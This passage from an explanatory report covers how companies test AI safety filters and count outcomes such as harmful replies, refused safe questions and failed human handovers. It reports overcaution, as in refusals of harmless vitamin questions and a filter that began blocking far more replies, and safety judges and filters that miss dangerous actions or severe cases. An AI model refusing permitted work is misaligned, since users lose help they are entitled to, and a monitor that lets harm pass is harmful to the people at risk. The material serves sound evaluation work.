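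| **Repeat test** | All of the above, after any change to the model, instructions or documents | No case that used to pass now fails. |

A reply's wording may change between versions, so Zhou checks whether it still follows the rules, not whether the text is identical. Staff should add every failure they find in use to the fixed set and run the set on a schedule, because a supplier can change a model without telling its customers, as Cass did with Tessa.

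Zhou suggests running all the tests for a new model provider and a smaller selection for minor changes to the instructions. The smaller selection seems too lax for a safety filter. The mental-health filter built by Lyu and colleagues began to block far more replies mainly because of reworded questions. Once the tests are automated, repeating all of them takes little effort.

The tests should use the same interface that customers use, since the form of the answer alone can change a triage score. Some test conversations should come from people rather than models. According to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a small version of Llama Guard 3 separated risky from harmless synthetic conversations almost perfectly but scored only 0.695 on human-written ones, where 0.5 is chance. Testers can start with published sets such as SonderMind's (2026), which has 200 multi-turn scenarios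 for testing filters on users' messages and 100 for filters on replies, though SonderMind warns that they are "not a standalone certificate of safety".

Before running tests, the company has to decide which results will stop a release. A pharmacy might block the release over one dangerous reply about an overdose, but only require a fix for a few unnecessary refusals to answer questions about vitamins. Zhou recommends setting such limits but doesn't propose figures, and nobody has yet tested the framework across several organisations. Even if a system passes 300 high-risk tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be 1%.

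### What to count

A filter's miss rate doesn't show what happened to the customer, so the company should count outcomes.

| Outcome | Compare with | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful replies sent** | All high-risk conversations | Experts read the final replies, including those that no filter flagged. |
| **Safe questions refused** | All safe questions | Staff run the look-alike tests and read a sample of real refusals. |
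| **People who needed a person and did not reach one** | Everyone who needed a person | Staff follow each handover until someone answers, and look for conversations that should have had one. |

Companies can easily overlook the third outcome, because most systems record a handover as a success as soon as the software requests it. One judge in Yang's study missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if sending a case to a human counted as catching it, and 9.8% if it didn't. If an assistant hands over 300 conversations in a month and 45 of those customers give up before anyone answers, the filter has caught all 300 cases, but 45 people have received no help.

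A low failure rate across all conversations can hide a much higher one among people at risk. In a random sample of 600 Ash conversations, clinicians found that all six people at risk received crisis resources, so Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate at no more than about 0.5% of all conversations. But six cases are too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly half among people who need those resources.

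Companies should also report results for the most severe cases separately. In *MHDash* (2026), one model ranked cases by severity fairly well overall but identified none of the severe ones. A company that reports only an average could miss such a failure.
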